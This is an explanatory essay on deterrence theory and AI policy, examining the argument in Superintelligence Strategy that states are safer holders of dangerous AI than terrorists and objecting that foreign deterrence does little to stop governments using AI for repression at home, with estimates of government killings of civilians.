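# Deterrence and a state's use of AI on its own population

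## Why are states said to be safer holders of dangerous AI?

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening whoever might commit it with harm that outweighs the expected gain. Nuclear-armed governments have relied on it since the early Cold War to keep one another from attacking. Some writers on AI safety now apply the idea to AI systems that could help design a biological weapon or break into a power grid. They argue that such systems are safer with states than with private groups, because threats of retaliation work on states but mostly fail on terrorists. One objection is that foreign threats may restrain attacks across borders but do little to stop a government from using the same systems against its own population, through surveillance, repression or mass killing.

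*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents a prominent recent version of the argument and borrows from nuclear strategy to propose how governments should handle advanced AI. Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Eric Schmidt once ran Google; and Alexandr Wang came from the data company Scale AI. They worry mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", but also about weaker systems that could help a small group do great damage.

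### What makes a threat work

Trager and Zagorcheva (2006), in *Deterring Terrorism*, set out what deterrence requires besides a frightening threat. The threatened party must understand the threat, and weighing gains against losses must have some influence on what it does. The party making the threat must be able to reach something the other side values. It must also have a reason to follow through after the act, when the damage is done and retaliation may bring further losses. The retaliator also has to know who committed the act, a condition so easily met between two countries that people forget it.

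Glaser (2011), in *Deterrence of Cyber Attacks and U.S. National Security*, gives the rule that ties these together. An attacker holds back when the expected costs of an attack exceed the expected benefits. In symbols, an actor refrains when

p × C > B

where p is the probability, by the actor's own estimate, that punishment will follow, C is what the punishment would cost that actor, and B is the gain it expects from the act. Strategists call p the credibility of the threat.

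Suppose a successful attack would be worth 100 to the attacker and has an even chance of success, so that B is 50. A punishment that would set the attacker back 200 will deter the attack if the attacker thinks it 30 percent likely, since 0.3 × 200 is 60. If the attacker then becomes confident of hiding and p drops to 10 percent, the expected punishment falls to 20 and the attack goes ahead, even though the threatened punishment hasn't changed.

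The simple inequality leaves out the chance of being punished without attacking. Trager and Zagorcheva insist that every deterrent threat contains an offer to leave the other side alone if it holds back. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, finds the same element, under the name of reassurance, in the strategist Thomas Schelling's work. An actor who expects punishment either way gains nothing by restraint, so p should be the extra probability of punishment that the act brings. If the attacker above expects punishment with 30 percent probability after an attack and 25 percent without one, the threat counts for only 0.05 × 200, or 10, which is too little to deter the attack.

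The argument so far concerns deterrence by punishment. Deterrence by denial changes the other side of the inequality. A government that hardens its targets lowers an attacker's chance of success, which reduces B until the attempt is no longer worthwhile.

### Why terrorists are the hard case

President George W. Bush gave the popular version of the problem in his *Commencement Address at the United States Military Academy in West Point* (2002), saying that deterrence "means nothing against shadowy terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend."

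A terrorist group can fail every one of the conditions. Its members may be scattered and hidden, so that it has "no return address", as scholars of terrorism put it. AI could make this worse. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese members of a dialogue on AI and security, Kyle Chan warns that a group might disguise an attack on one country to look as if it came from another. An attacker who intends to die also has little left for a retaliator to take, so C falls towards zero.

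The retaliator may also lack the will to punish. Punishing militants and their financiers often requires help from other governments, which ask for concessions that can come to seem too great. Trager and Zagorcheva also accept that deterrence is impossible when a group wants exactly what a state most wants to prevent, because no arrangement exists that both would prefer to fighting. The last objection is that terrorists are fanatics who do not weigh costs at all, in which case the inequality does not describe them.

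Trager and Zagorcheva think this picture is greatly exaggerated. Its weakest part is the claim that terrorists are irrational, since terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose tactics that serve them. A large attack also needs financiers, logisticians and suppliers, some of whom are far less committed than the bomber and have money and liberty to lose. It also takes time to prepare, and planning for the attacks of September 11, 2001 began as early as 1996. Early in a plot, success is a remote prospect, so B is small and a fairly modest threat can outweigh it.

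Even people who are ready to die care about their cause, so a state can deter them by threatening it. Trager and Zagorcheva study the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, an armed movement in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of its political goals and let it understand that it could lose those gains if it cooperated with al-Qaida or the Southeast Asian network Jemaah Islamiah.

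This weakens the argument for states less than it might seem. In his post announcing *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks wrote that nonstate actors "cannot be subject to robust deterrence", and the word "robust" matters. Trager and Zagorcheva give good reason to think that some threats work on some groups some of the time. Such partial deterrence is useful against car bombs, but a policy that restrains nine out of ten groups from using an engineered pathogen has still failed.

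### From deterrence to a rule about who holds what

Hendrycks and colleagues do not number their premises, but their reasoning comes to this:

1. Advanced AI will give its holders the means to cause catastrophe, for instance by engineering a pathogen or disabling critical infrastructure.
2. A deliberate catastrophe takes both capability and intent, so a policy can work on either.
3. Great powers have much to lose and rivals able to hurt them, so threats can constrain their intent.
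4. Threats cannot reliably constrain the intent of rogue actors.
5. Safety from rogue actors therefore depends on denying them the capability.
6. The most dangerous AI should therefore stay with actors whom threats can restrain.

Premises 3 and 4 distinguish states from other possible holders of dangerous AI. Premise 5 leads to nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities, or the materials needed for them, from spreading to more holders. Hendrycks and colleagues propose three ways to do this. Governments would track high-end AI chips, much as they track fissile material. Developers would guard the weights of their strongest models, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run them. AI companies would build in safeguards against malicious use, much as DNA synthesis firms screen orders for known pathogens.

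Even advice on security treats states and terrorists differently. Hendrycks's post puts protection against terrorists and disloyal insiders ahead of protection against a superpower's spies. He considers stopping the spies far harder and arguably much less crucial. On this view, if Chinese intelligence steals an American model, the United States can at least threaten China. Hendrycks also expects rivals to cooperate in keeping chips away from terrorists, noting that the United States already has an interest in Russia knowing where its own fissile material is. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors to the Brookings collection, likewise proposes that the United States and China restrict third parties' access to the most dangerous capabilities without constraining each other's AI development.

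Three contributors to the same collection give reasons to doubt that denial is feasible. Chan observes that several hundred dollars buys access to frontier models. Zheng thinks AI is spreading faster than any earlier strategic technology. Qi Haotian questions the distinction between states and everyone else, because models, cloud services, skilled people and open-source tools all move between the two. If Qi is right, leaving dangerous AI to states would not by itself keep it from anyone else.

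Step 6 depends on the unlisted assumption that somebody would punish a great power for causing the catastrophes worth preventing.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

For superintelligence itself, premise 3 takes the form of what Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that endangers them.

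If the United States set out to build superintelligence well ahead of everyone else, its developers might lose control of the system, which would endanger every country. If they kept control, the United States could acquire weapons capable of defeating a nuclear deterrent and dictate terms to China and Russia. Both outcomes would put the survival of China and Russia at risk, so they would have reason to stop the project before it finished.

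Rival states would start with espionage and covert operations that degrade a training run. They could then escalate to open cyberattacks, and after that to physical attacks on datacenters. An American government that foresees this has reason not to begin the race. To keep the standoff from turning into war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states tell one another in advance what the steps of escalation are, build datacenters far from cities, and allow rivals some view inside them.

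Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" would trigger the sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defense of the proposal, is more specific. Its clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems engineers the next generation of AI without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think that states must define the line precisely. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and although nobody has published the exact threshold, no rival seems eager to test it. Each of these triggers is a danger to the state that would carry out the sabotage.

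MAIM is an unusual kind of deterrence that Hendrycks and Khoja describe as preemption and liken to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. It needs no retaliation, because the sabotage comes before any attack. It also needs no attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if no one can prove who was responsible. In terms of the inequality, MAIM resembles denial more than punishment because it works chiefly by destroying B.

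Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection to this from Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, and his colleagues. A government loses its AI program whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is sabotaged. But the loss is certain if it gives in and only likely if it defies the threat, so defiance is the better bet if nothing else is at stake.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that other things are at stake. Hardening a project against sabotage diverts resources from research. A state that ignores repeated warnings also confirms its belligerent intentions, which gives its rivals grounds for sterner measures. This seems right as far as it goes, but the argument works by reintroducing punishment. Losing a datacenter deters the racing government less than the prospect of what might follow.

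### Which states, and how many of them

These arguments don't imply that states in general are safe. Hendrycks and colleagues count some states as rogue actors, which they define as "terrorist groups and small pariah states".

Excluding small pariah states from the safer holders seems odd at first, because such a state has a capital, an army and a ruler who wants to survive, so it has plenty to lose and others know where to retaliate. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that powerful states can probably deter even highly motivated governments from sponsoring large terrorist attacks, because the response would grow with the attack. But the exclusion has a precedent in Bush's West Point speech, which grouped "unbalanced dictators" with terrorists on the ground that they might fire their weapons or secretly pass them to terrorist allies. The secret transfer is the better reason, because the victim would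 not know which state to retaliate against.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a multipolar arrangement, in which several "responsible states" possess the models that could be turned into weapons, and they oppose a single government project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks's post gives practical reasons, to do with foreign rivals, why an American "Manhattan Project" for AI would be a mistake. Rivals could easily find its datacenters and would sabotage them. Many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries, and many others would fail to get a security clearance. Securing the project against a superpower would take so much time and money that American competitiveness would suffer.

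Hendrycks and colleagues would confine destabilizing AI to "rational actors" and "more responsible states", but these descriptions are not equivalent, and they never define "responsible". For the purposes of deterrence, a rational government is one that responds to threats, and the argument from deterrence supports trusting it to that extent. "Responsible" suggests much more, perhaps careful engineering, respect for law, or decent treatment of citizens, and a government can respond to threats without any of these. Hendrycks and colleagues mention totalitarian rule in passing and propose giving citizens their own computing power, but neither remark explains what makes a state responsible.

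### Can great powers deter one another over AI?

Premise 3 is supported by one large piece of historical evidence, nuclear deterrence. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that it has held so far, with no major direct conflict between nuclear-armed rivals. Critics of MAIM have concentrated on whether this success carries over to AI.

Delaney breaks the proposal into three claims and estimates the probability of each, taking the United States as the leader and China as the likely saboteur. He thinks it about 70 percent likely that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect that, he thinks it about 60 percent likely that it will act and delay American development by at least six months. If China acts, he thinks it about 60 percent likely that the United States will back down rather than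 risk a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives a probability of roughly 25 percent that all three claims hold.

That one-in-four figure depends on more than whether states can be deterred. Part of the shortfall comes from the possibility that China will not see the danger coming, and part from China's own fear of retaliation, especially if it were to strike American soil. In the second case, the scheme fails because China is the one deterred. The last estimate, a 60 percent chance that a great power gives way under pressure, bears most directly on premise 3, and it falls short of assurance. These estimates are one analyst's judgments, with no experiment behind them.

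Other critics doubt that a rival could see or do enough to make its threat credible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats *Superintelligence Strategy* as one version of a regime that stays stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and has sufficient means to sabotage them. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, contends that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert interference, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. It also notes that MAIM may presuppose that states put their own survival and security first. A government that cared more about dominance would value the race more highly (a larger B), and a threat that stopped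 a cautious rival might not stop it.

Lonergan distinguishes between deterring a state from developing superintelligence and deterring a particular use of AI. Development is hard to deter because nobody can say exactly what superintelligence would look like or which signs would show that a rival was close. The benefits may also be so large that no threat outweighs them. Deterring a particular use is more promising. She compares cyber conflict, where great powers have largely failed to stop one another from building and employing malicious tools but have had more success in preventing specific attacks. Most of the criticism of MAIM concerns development. The argument that states are safer holders is stronger for use, especially when a government is deciding whether to turn an AI-enabled weapon on a country that can strike back.

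## Why does foreign retaliation not cover what a government does at home?

Citizens cannot strike back at their own government in the way that a rival state can. Deterrence between states may therefore do little about domestic repression, meaning a government's use of surveillance, censorship, imprisonment or violence to control people under its own rule. The objection runs as follows:

1. A threat of retaliation restrains a government only if someone is able and willing to carry it out.
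2. When a government attacks another state, the victim usually has armed forces and strong reasons to use them.
3. When a government represses its own people, the victims have no comparable force.
4. Foreign states have such force, but they would bear the cost of using it and gain little.
5. A government therefore has much less to fear from foreign retaliation when it acts at home.
6. So evidence that threats restrain governments abroad is not evidence that threats restrain them at home.

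Great powers can still deter one another if all of this is true, but that deterrence gives less reason to think the people they govern are safe.

John Locke made an argument of the same form against absolute monarchy in section 93 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He agreed with the monarchy's defenders that subjects need laws and judges to protect them from one another, but asked what protects them from the ruler. He compared people who accept only the first protection to people who take care to avoid polecats and foxes but are "content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions."

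In the AI version of Locke's analogy, the foxes are terrorists and the lions are states. Nonproliferation keeps dangerous systems from the foxes by leaving them with the lions. The analogy understates the danger from terrorists, because Locke's foxes do limited mischief, whereas a small group with an engineered pathogen might kill as many people as a government could. But Locke wanted the law to bind the ruler as well, and never suggested that people should stop guarding against foxes. The objection likewise supports adding restraints on states more than relaxing those on terrorists.

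### Where the contrast is weakest

The contrast between foreign and domestic victims is a matter of degree. A small country without nuclear weapons or allies can do little to retaliate against a great power, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 although it was bound to meet some resistance. The contrast is sharpest when the foreign victim is another great power, the case Hendrycks and colleagues mainly have in mind.

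Citizens can revolt, strike or refuse orders, but that pressure comes from inside the country and does not depend on foreign threats. They have no organized force that would survive an attack by their own government and could retaliate afterwards. The army that would respond to a foreign attack on them takes its orders from that government.

Some weapons used at home would also harm other countries. If a government released an engineered pathogen against a rebellious province, the disease would probably spread abroad, and foreign governments would have much the same reasons to respond as after a direct attack. The objection is therefore weakest for pandemics, one of the main dangers discussed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and strongest for tools whose harm can stop at the border, such as mass surveillance, automated censorship and armed police drones.

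### Threats on behalf of other people

Foreign governments could still threaten to retaliate on behalf of a population that cannot do so itself. Threatening to retaliate on another's behalf is called extended deterrence, and it usually protects an allied state. *Nuclear weapons in military alliances* (2024), from the Stockholm arms-control institute SIPRI, examines countries without nuclear weapons that rely on the protection, or "nuclear umbrella", of a nuclear-armed ally, as Finland and Sweden have done since they joined NATO.

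Such promises are hard to believe even between close allies, because the patron would be risking its own cities for someone else's. *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* (2014) attributes the British and French nuclear arsenals to doubts that the United States would defend Western Europe. But a patron can make the promise believable. According to the same paper, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea did without nuclear weapons in large part because of their American alliances.

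A state that promises to defend an ally usually makes the promise credible by signing a treaty, stationing troops on the ally's soil, and having an obvious stake in the ally's survival. A population threatened by its own government can't get a defense treaty, because the government with the authority to sign one is the one threatening it. It also hosts no foreign soldiers whose deaths would draw their country into the fight. Other states have a smaller stake in protecting it, because a rival that conquers an ally grows stronger, while a foreign dictator who imprisons dissidents leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged.

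Retaliation may also fall on the wrong people. A threat to destroy a rival's cities can deter an attack abroad, but destroying them in response to repression would kill the people the threat was supposed to protect. An outside government needs a punishment that hurts the ruler but not the population. It can freeze the ruler's assets, seek a criminal indictment or try to kill him with a precise strike. Each of these is either a much smaller punishment than war or much harder to deliver, so C shrinks along with p.

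Reassurance is also harder to give. A ruler who stays in power through repression may lose office, and perhaps his life, if he stops repressing people. Foreign governments can promise not to attack him, but they can't guarantee his safety from his own people.

Outsiders usually gain little by intervening, but there are exceptions. Repression can send refugees across borders or start wars that spread, and voters in other countries sometimes demand action. Outside powers have at times fought to stop killing in another country. But the prospect of intervention deters a ruler only if he expects it, and the reasons above give him grounds to doubt that it will happen.

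### Sovereignty, secrecy and small steps

International law treats an attack on another state differently from a government's violence against its own people. The United Nations Charter recognizes a state's right to defend itself against armed attack. It also bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures by the Security Council. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto those measures, so the governments most likely to hold the most powerful AI can block any authorized use of force against themselves. A determined government might intervene anyway, but the law makes intervention harder politically and gives reluctant governments a respectable reason to stay out.

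North Korea illustrates how little foreign pressure can do to deter a government from abusing its own people. A UN inquiry found in 2014 that its government had committed crimes against humanity. The UN human rights office's follow-up review in 2025 concluded that "No other population is under such restrictions in today's world", according to the BBC's *North Korea executing more people for sharing foreign films and TV*. In November 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly condemned North Korea's record for the 22nd year running, and added concerns about digital surveillance and technology-enabled repression. IANS's *UN committee adopts North Korean human rights resolution for 22nd year* (2026) gives the vote as 95 to 14, with 58 abstentions. China and Russia voted against. General Assembly resolutions of this kind carry no penalty.

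North Korea appealed to its sovereignty in response to the draft UN resolution on its human rights. Euronews headlined its report *North Korea tells EU to 'mind its own business' on human rights* (2026). The United States abstained for the first time, after co-sponsoring the resolution for 22 years. It objected to a reference to the International Criminal Court, which it accuses of infringing national sovereignty. Jooheon Kim notes in *US declines to support UN resolution on North Korean human rights* (2026) that the United States had not raised this objection a year earlier.

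The American delegate insisted that the abstention was not a judgment on conditions in North Korea. But President Trump was then hoping for talks with Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, and the timing suggests that this may have influenced the decision. Even if the legal objection was sincere, the episode shows how easily a government can put other concerns ahead of the treatment of a foreign population.

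Secrecy makes foreign retaliation even less likely. Outsiders would know who was responsible for repression but may not know what has happened, whereas the damage from a terrorist attack is visible even when the attacker is unknown. The 2025 review of North Korea relies on interviews with more than 300 people who had fled, so its evidence became available only after they got out. AI surveillance could be even harder to document, because a camera network that tracks dissidents looks much like one that tracks car thieves.

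Repression also tends to arrive in small steps, whereas an invading army visibly crosses a border. The BBC reports that North Korea has tightened its control through at least six new laws since 2015. Cyprus Mail's *North Korea deepens repression with more surveillance and executions* (2025) describes harsher punishments over the same period, including the death penalty for sharing foreign television dramas. Human Rights Watch's *UN Report Highlights North Korea’s Deepening Repression* (2026) cites reports in late 2026 of more frequent public executions as the background to a UN expert's address to the General Assembly committee. It is difficult to identify which law or execution should have prompted foreign governments to act if earlier ones had not.

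A ruler who doubts that foreign governments would fight over repression, however severe, has no reason to be cautious. Hendrycks and Khoja's point that a vague red line can still deter is of little help here, because it holds only where rivals expect retaliation once an act is severe enough.

### The same gain at home and abroad

Suppose a government could gain 50 either by seizing territory from a nuclear-armed neighbor or by crushing an opposition movement at home. The numbers are invented, and p is again the extra probability of punishment that the act brings.

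| Invented figures | Attack on the neighbor | Crackdown at home |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the government (B) | 50 | 50 |
| Cost of military retaliation (C) | 500 | 500 |
| Probability of retaliation (p) | 60% | 2% |
| Expected punishment (p × C) | 300 | 10 |
| Result | Holds back | Goes ahead |

With C at 500, any probability of retaliation above 10 percent would deter either act. The probability that the neighbor retaliates is well above that, while the probability that outsiders do is far below it. If the government would lose 60 from sanctions and thinks them 50 percent likely, they raise the expected punishment for the crackdown by 30, to 40, which is still less than the 50 needed to deter it.

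Holding B equal overstates how well deterrence works. A ruler who expects the opposition to overthrow him is protecting everything he has, so the crackdown might be worth 400 to him. Even a 60 percent chance of military retaliation, as credible as the neighbor's own threat, would then produce an expected punishment of only 300, and he would still go ahead.

The 2 percent comes from outsiders' own calculation. If an outside government would lose 200 in a war and values stopping the crackdown at 20, it stays out. If the ruler splits the crackdown into ten smaller measures, the outsider values stopping each one at about 2 but would still lose 200 in a war.

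If the repressive government has nuclear weapons, the harm a state would expect from fighting it rises from 200 to 2,000. A neighbor fighting for its survival might value resistance at 5,000, so it would still fight. The outside government would intervene only if it cared a hundred times as much about the crackdown as it does now. A state's own arsenal therefore does most to discourage those with the least at stake, who usually include the foreigners who might act for its citizens.

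### How a state's own deterrent protects it

A stronger form of the objection is that the weapons great powers use to deter one another would also protect each of them from outsiders who wanted to stop repression. Deterrence would then remove some of the protection citizens had against their own governments.

American policy towards North Korea is close to a real example of what the table shows. Washington promises to end Kim's regime if it uses nuclear weapons (Bennett, 2026, *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*). It makes no such promise about crimes against North Koreans. Carrying out such a promise would be extremely dangerous. SIPRI estimates that North Korea has about 60 warheads (reported in Croucher, 2026, *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea’s Little Rocket Man*). Under a 2022 law, it would launch them automatically if an attack endangered the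 command of its nuclear forces.

Rulers seem to understand that nuclear weapons protect them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in November 2026 that Kim Jong Un's nuclear ambitions are more about keeping his regime in power than about expansion, according to Jooheon Kim's *Rubio says Kim Jong Un wants nukes for regime survival* (2026). González (2022) concludes more broadly, from case studies of North Korea, Iraq, Iran and Libya, that nuclear weapons can guarantee the political survival of authoritarian leaders and their elites. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, autocrats may have learned from recent history to associate the end of a nuclear program with the end of the regime and the death of its leader.

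These sources explain why autocrats want nuclear weapons, but they don't show that the weapons cause repression. North Korea's history is evidence against that simple explanation. The country first tested a nuclear weapon only in 2006, while Human Rights Watch's *North Korea lost decade of rights abuses* (2025) notes that the 2014 UN inquiry documented decades of abuses.

Foreign governments were also reluctant to attack before that test. *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (Park and Kidron, 2026) describes the crisis of 1994, when the United States planned to strike the nuclear facilities at Yongbyon. President Kim Young-sam of South Korea pleaded with the American ambassador and President Clinton to call it off, arguing that war would kill countless people and wreck the Korean economy. If South Korea's government would not risk war to stop a weapons program that threatened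 its own safety, it was unlikely to do so over the treatment of North Korean prisoners. North Korea's nuclear weapons have since made such a war much more dangerous.

Iran had no nuclear deterrent, and the United States struck roughly 1,000 targets there on the first day of the 2026 war, with unusually good intelligence on where Iran's leaders were. Many senior figures died, but the structure of government survived, as Bennett stresses. A regime without a nuclear deterrent is therefore open to attack, but its ruler may reasonably expect it to survive even a very heavy one. That expectation lowers C for any government weighing a crackdown.

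There is little direct evidence on whether nuclear weapons make governments more repressive. Only nine countries have them, too few to draw confident statistical conclusions. Rulers who fear overthrow may also want nuclear weapons most, so a correlation between nuclear weapons and repression would not show which caused the other.

Research on related questions gives some support to the idea that a state's external security affects its domestic politics. *The arsenal and the ballot box* argues that nuclear weapons hinder democracy, partly because a handful of people can use them within minutes. That argument is about control over the weapons themselves rather than surveillance or killing. Tamamizu (2026), in *Shielding the State, Shaking the Regime*, finds that military commitments between countries can change how governments, rival elites and armed challengers behave towards one another at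 home. Nonaggression and neutrality pacts had no systematic effect of this sort. These findings are about alliances, however, and may not apply to nuclear arsenals.

Nuclear weapons do not protect a regime from its own people. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 despite having thousands of warheads. But nuclear weapons do seem to protect a regime from foreign intervention, and there is reason to expect the same of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A government that held one could use it to threaten anyone who tried to interfere in its internal affairs.

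### Repression in the proposal itself

Hendrycks and colleagues recognize the danger, writing in their discussion of superweapons that AI-driven surveillance might enable an "unshakable totalitarian regime". In their introduction, they list AI-powered mass surveillance among the questions to grapple with. They later warn, in a passage on political stability, that AI could enable surveillance and the suppression of content on an unprecedented scale.

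The paper offers no remedy aimed at a government that turns AI on its own population. Its passage on political stability moves straight to AI forecasting, which might help leaders and the public agree on facts but would not stop a secret police force. A table near the end matches threats to national security with responses, but none of its six rows covers this threat. The rows cover shifts in economic power, superweapons, terrorism, AI agents let loose, the gradual erosion of human control, and the loss of control over AI that improves itself.

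The closest they come to proposing a safeguard is in their discussion of automation, where they worry that a government might share out the wealth from AI and later withhold it. They therefore suggest giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease to others. This would give citizens leverage much like workers' power to withhold their labor.

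This is a check on government from inside the country, but it depends on the government continuing to honor the keys. To deter smuggling, Hendrycks and colleagues also want high-end chips to shut down unless they are periodically reauthorized. A government that could pressure whoever issues the authorizations might be able to switch off its citizens' share.

The proposed rules for AI agents have a similar weakness. Agents would have to be loyal to the people or organizations they work for and follow the spirit of the law. If a government writes the law and employs the agents, neither duty would do much to restrain it.

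The omission follows from how they frame the problem. They argue for viewing AI "through a national security lens", and national security is traditionally about protecting the state. A foreign government, a terrorist and an uncontrolled AI all count as threats to the state, while its own government hardly can. This is a legitimate choice of subject, but their conclusion about who should hold dangerous AI therefore rests on only some of the harms that holders could do.

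### Would domestic repression trigger MAIM?

States would have reason to sabotage only the AI projects that threaten them, and in most cases surveillance in one country would not endanger another. A police ministry can track faces, read messages and rank citizens by loyalty with AI systems that already exist. It does not need to attempt an intelligence recursion or seek dominance over anyone abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable uses so that ordinary datacenters stay safe. A rival worried about its own survival would probably consider a datacenter that runs domestic surveillance acceptable.

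Under one proposal for inspections, AI systems would examine code and commands inside a datacenter and report whether it complied with agreed limits. To protect secrets, the report might reveal only whether the facility was creating new destabilizing models. A datacenter used entirely to watch the local population could pass because it wouldn't be creating such models.

MAIM might still help in the extreme case of permanent totalitarian rule. If such rule required superintelligence, rivals would have their own reasons to sabotage the project, which would incidentally protect the population. The warning about an unshakable regime directly follows a sentence about a state that achieves a strategic monopoly through AI, meaning enough power to put its rivals at its mercy. But the argument doesn't show that permanent totalitarian rule requires superintelligence, and a government could do a great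 deal of harm with much less capable AI.

Foreign governments could also sabotage surveillance systems for the sake of the people under them. They could use much the same techniques, and cyberattacks would cost less than an invasion. But the target might treat the sabotage as an attack and retaliate in kind. A great power that relies on its own surveillance would also have good reason not to make such sabotage normal.

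## How many people do governments kill at home, compared with wars and terrorism?

How much the gap in deterrence matters depends on how much harm governments do at home. Even the lowest estimates of how many civilians governments deliberately killed in the twentieth century are in the tens of millions, while terrorists have killed several hundred thousand people since 1970. However, the most quoted totals for governments are less reliable than they look, and they include many people who were not citizens of the state that killed them.

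### Rummel's count

Rudolph Rummel, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, made the best-known attempt to count these killings. He used the word "democide" for murder by a government, including genocide, political killing and massacre. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that democide killed about 169 million people from 1900 to 1987.

Rummel collected nearly 8,200 estimates for wars, massacres and related violence from more than a thousand sources. Some of the sources were propaganda, which he used only to set the ends of a range. For each regime he added up the lowest estimates for every episode and then the highest, reasoning that the true total was very unlikely to fall outside the two sums. He then chose a figure in between, guided by specialists on the country. For Communist China the sums were 6 million and 103 million, and he chose 35 million. He expected such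 figures to be wrong, and wrote that he would be amazed if later research came within 10 percent of them.

By 2005 Rummel's total for the whole century stood at 174 million, and late that year he raised it twice. Marginal Revolution's *Democide* (2005) reprints his explanation of the first increase. He had previously counted none of the deaths in China's famine of 1958 to 1962 as murder, but two books, Jung Chang's *Wild Swans* and the biography of Mao she wrote with Jon Halliday, persuaded him to count 38 million. The increase came from reclassifying these deaths as murder, not from a higher estimate of how many people starved.

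In December, Rummel (2005) revised his estimate a second time, after studying King Leopold's rule in the Congo. He added 50 million deaths under colonial rule, for which he had earlier counted 870,000, bringing his total to 262 million. He put combat deaths during the century at about 41 million, so by his count governments murdered more than six times as many people as died fighting.

According to an encyclopedia article on Akarinohon, critics object to his method for estimating killings by communist governments, and most scholars give lower figures. The method does seem likely to overestimate. Estimates can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, so a few wild guesses can raise both the top and the middle of the range.

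### Whose citizens were they?

Another political scientist, Benjamin Valentino, defines mass killing in *Final Solutions* as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. A *Foreign Affairs* review of the book gives a range of 60 million to 150 million victims of genocide and mass slaughter in the twentieth century. Famine accounts for much of the uncertainty here too, because many of the deaths under communist governments came from the forced collectivization of farming.

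Rummel counted foreigners killed by a government as well as its own people. His figures include 21 million victims of Nazi Germany and 6 million of Japan, most of whom lived in countries those states had invaded. The 50 million colonial victims lived under the governments that killed them, but few had the rights of citizens. Popular accounts often treat all these people as victims of their own governments. History of Information's *"Death by Government" 1900-1987 = 212 Million*, for example, describes Rummel's 212 million, the total after his first revision, as deaths "at the hands of one's own government".

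Removing these three groups from the 262 million leaves 185 million, and removing Mao's famine as well leaves 147 million, still more than three times the number of combat deaths. But about two thirds of the 147 million were killed by the Soviet Union and Communist China, and Rummel's critics object most to his figures for communist states.

A more cautious estimate starts from 60 million, the bottom of Valentino's range. Subtracting the same 27 million for Germany and Japan leaves 33 million, fewer than the combat deaths. This calculation is crude because it mixes two scholars' definitions. But it suggests that the toll at home was in the tens of millions, and that Rummel's ratio of six to one is unreliable when applied only to killing at home.

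The distinction matters for the objection because people under occupation once had an army to defend them, unlike a government's own citizens.

### Killings since 1989

Figures for recent decades are firmer because researchers at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden compile them from individual incidents. They define one-sided violence as armed force that a government or an organized group uses against civilians, and they include an actor once it has killed at least 25 civilians in a year. When they cannot tell which of two reports is more reliable, they generally use the lower number (Pettersson 2026, *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook*).

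The researchers don't count people whom a government kills in its prisons or other facilities, or deaths from hunger and disease. A modern Gulag could therefore kill a great many people and hardly appear in the data.

Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024), updated with the Uppsala figures to 2025, puts one-sided deaths since 1989 at about 1.3 million, out of 4.2 million deaths in armed conflict. Fighting between governments and rebels killed another 2.1 million people, wars between states 510,000, and fighting among nonstate groups 400,000. These last three figures cover both civilians and combatants, so they include some civilians killed by governments who are not counted in the 1.3 million.

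More than half of the one-sided deaths since 1989 occurred during a hundred days in Rwanda in 1994. UCDP's best estimate for the genocide is 759,800 deaths, though the number is very uncertain. UCDP's *Government of Rwanda* attributes all of them to the state because it treats the militias that did much of the killing as extensions of the government. On these figures, governments have committed at least 58 percent of one-sided killing since 1989. Without the genocide, the total number of one-sided deaths in that period is about 540,000.

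The choice of estimate for Rwanda alone makes a large difference to the world total. Tufts University gives at least 500,000 Tutsi dead, or 77 percent of those then living in the country. Using that minimum instead would lower the total by about 260,000, but it leaves out the Hutu moderates whom the killers also targeted.

Eck and Hultman (2007), in *One-sided Violence Against Civilians in War*, found that in civil conflicts from 1989 to 2004 rebels were more violent on the whole, while governments killed relatively few civilians except in the few years with mass killings.

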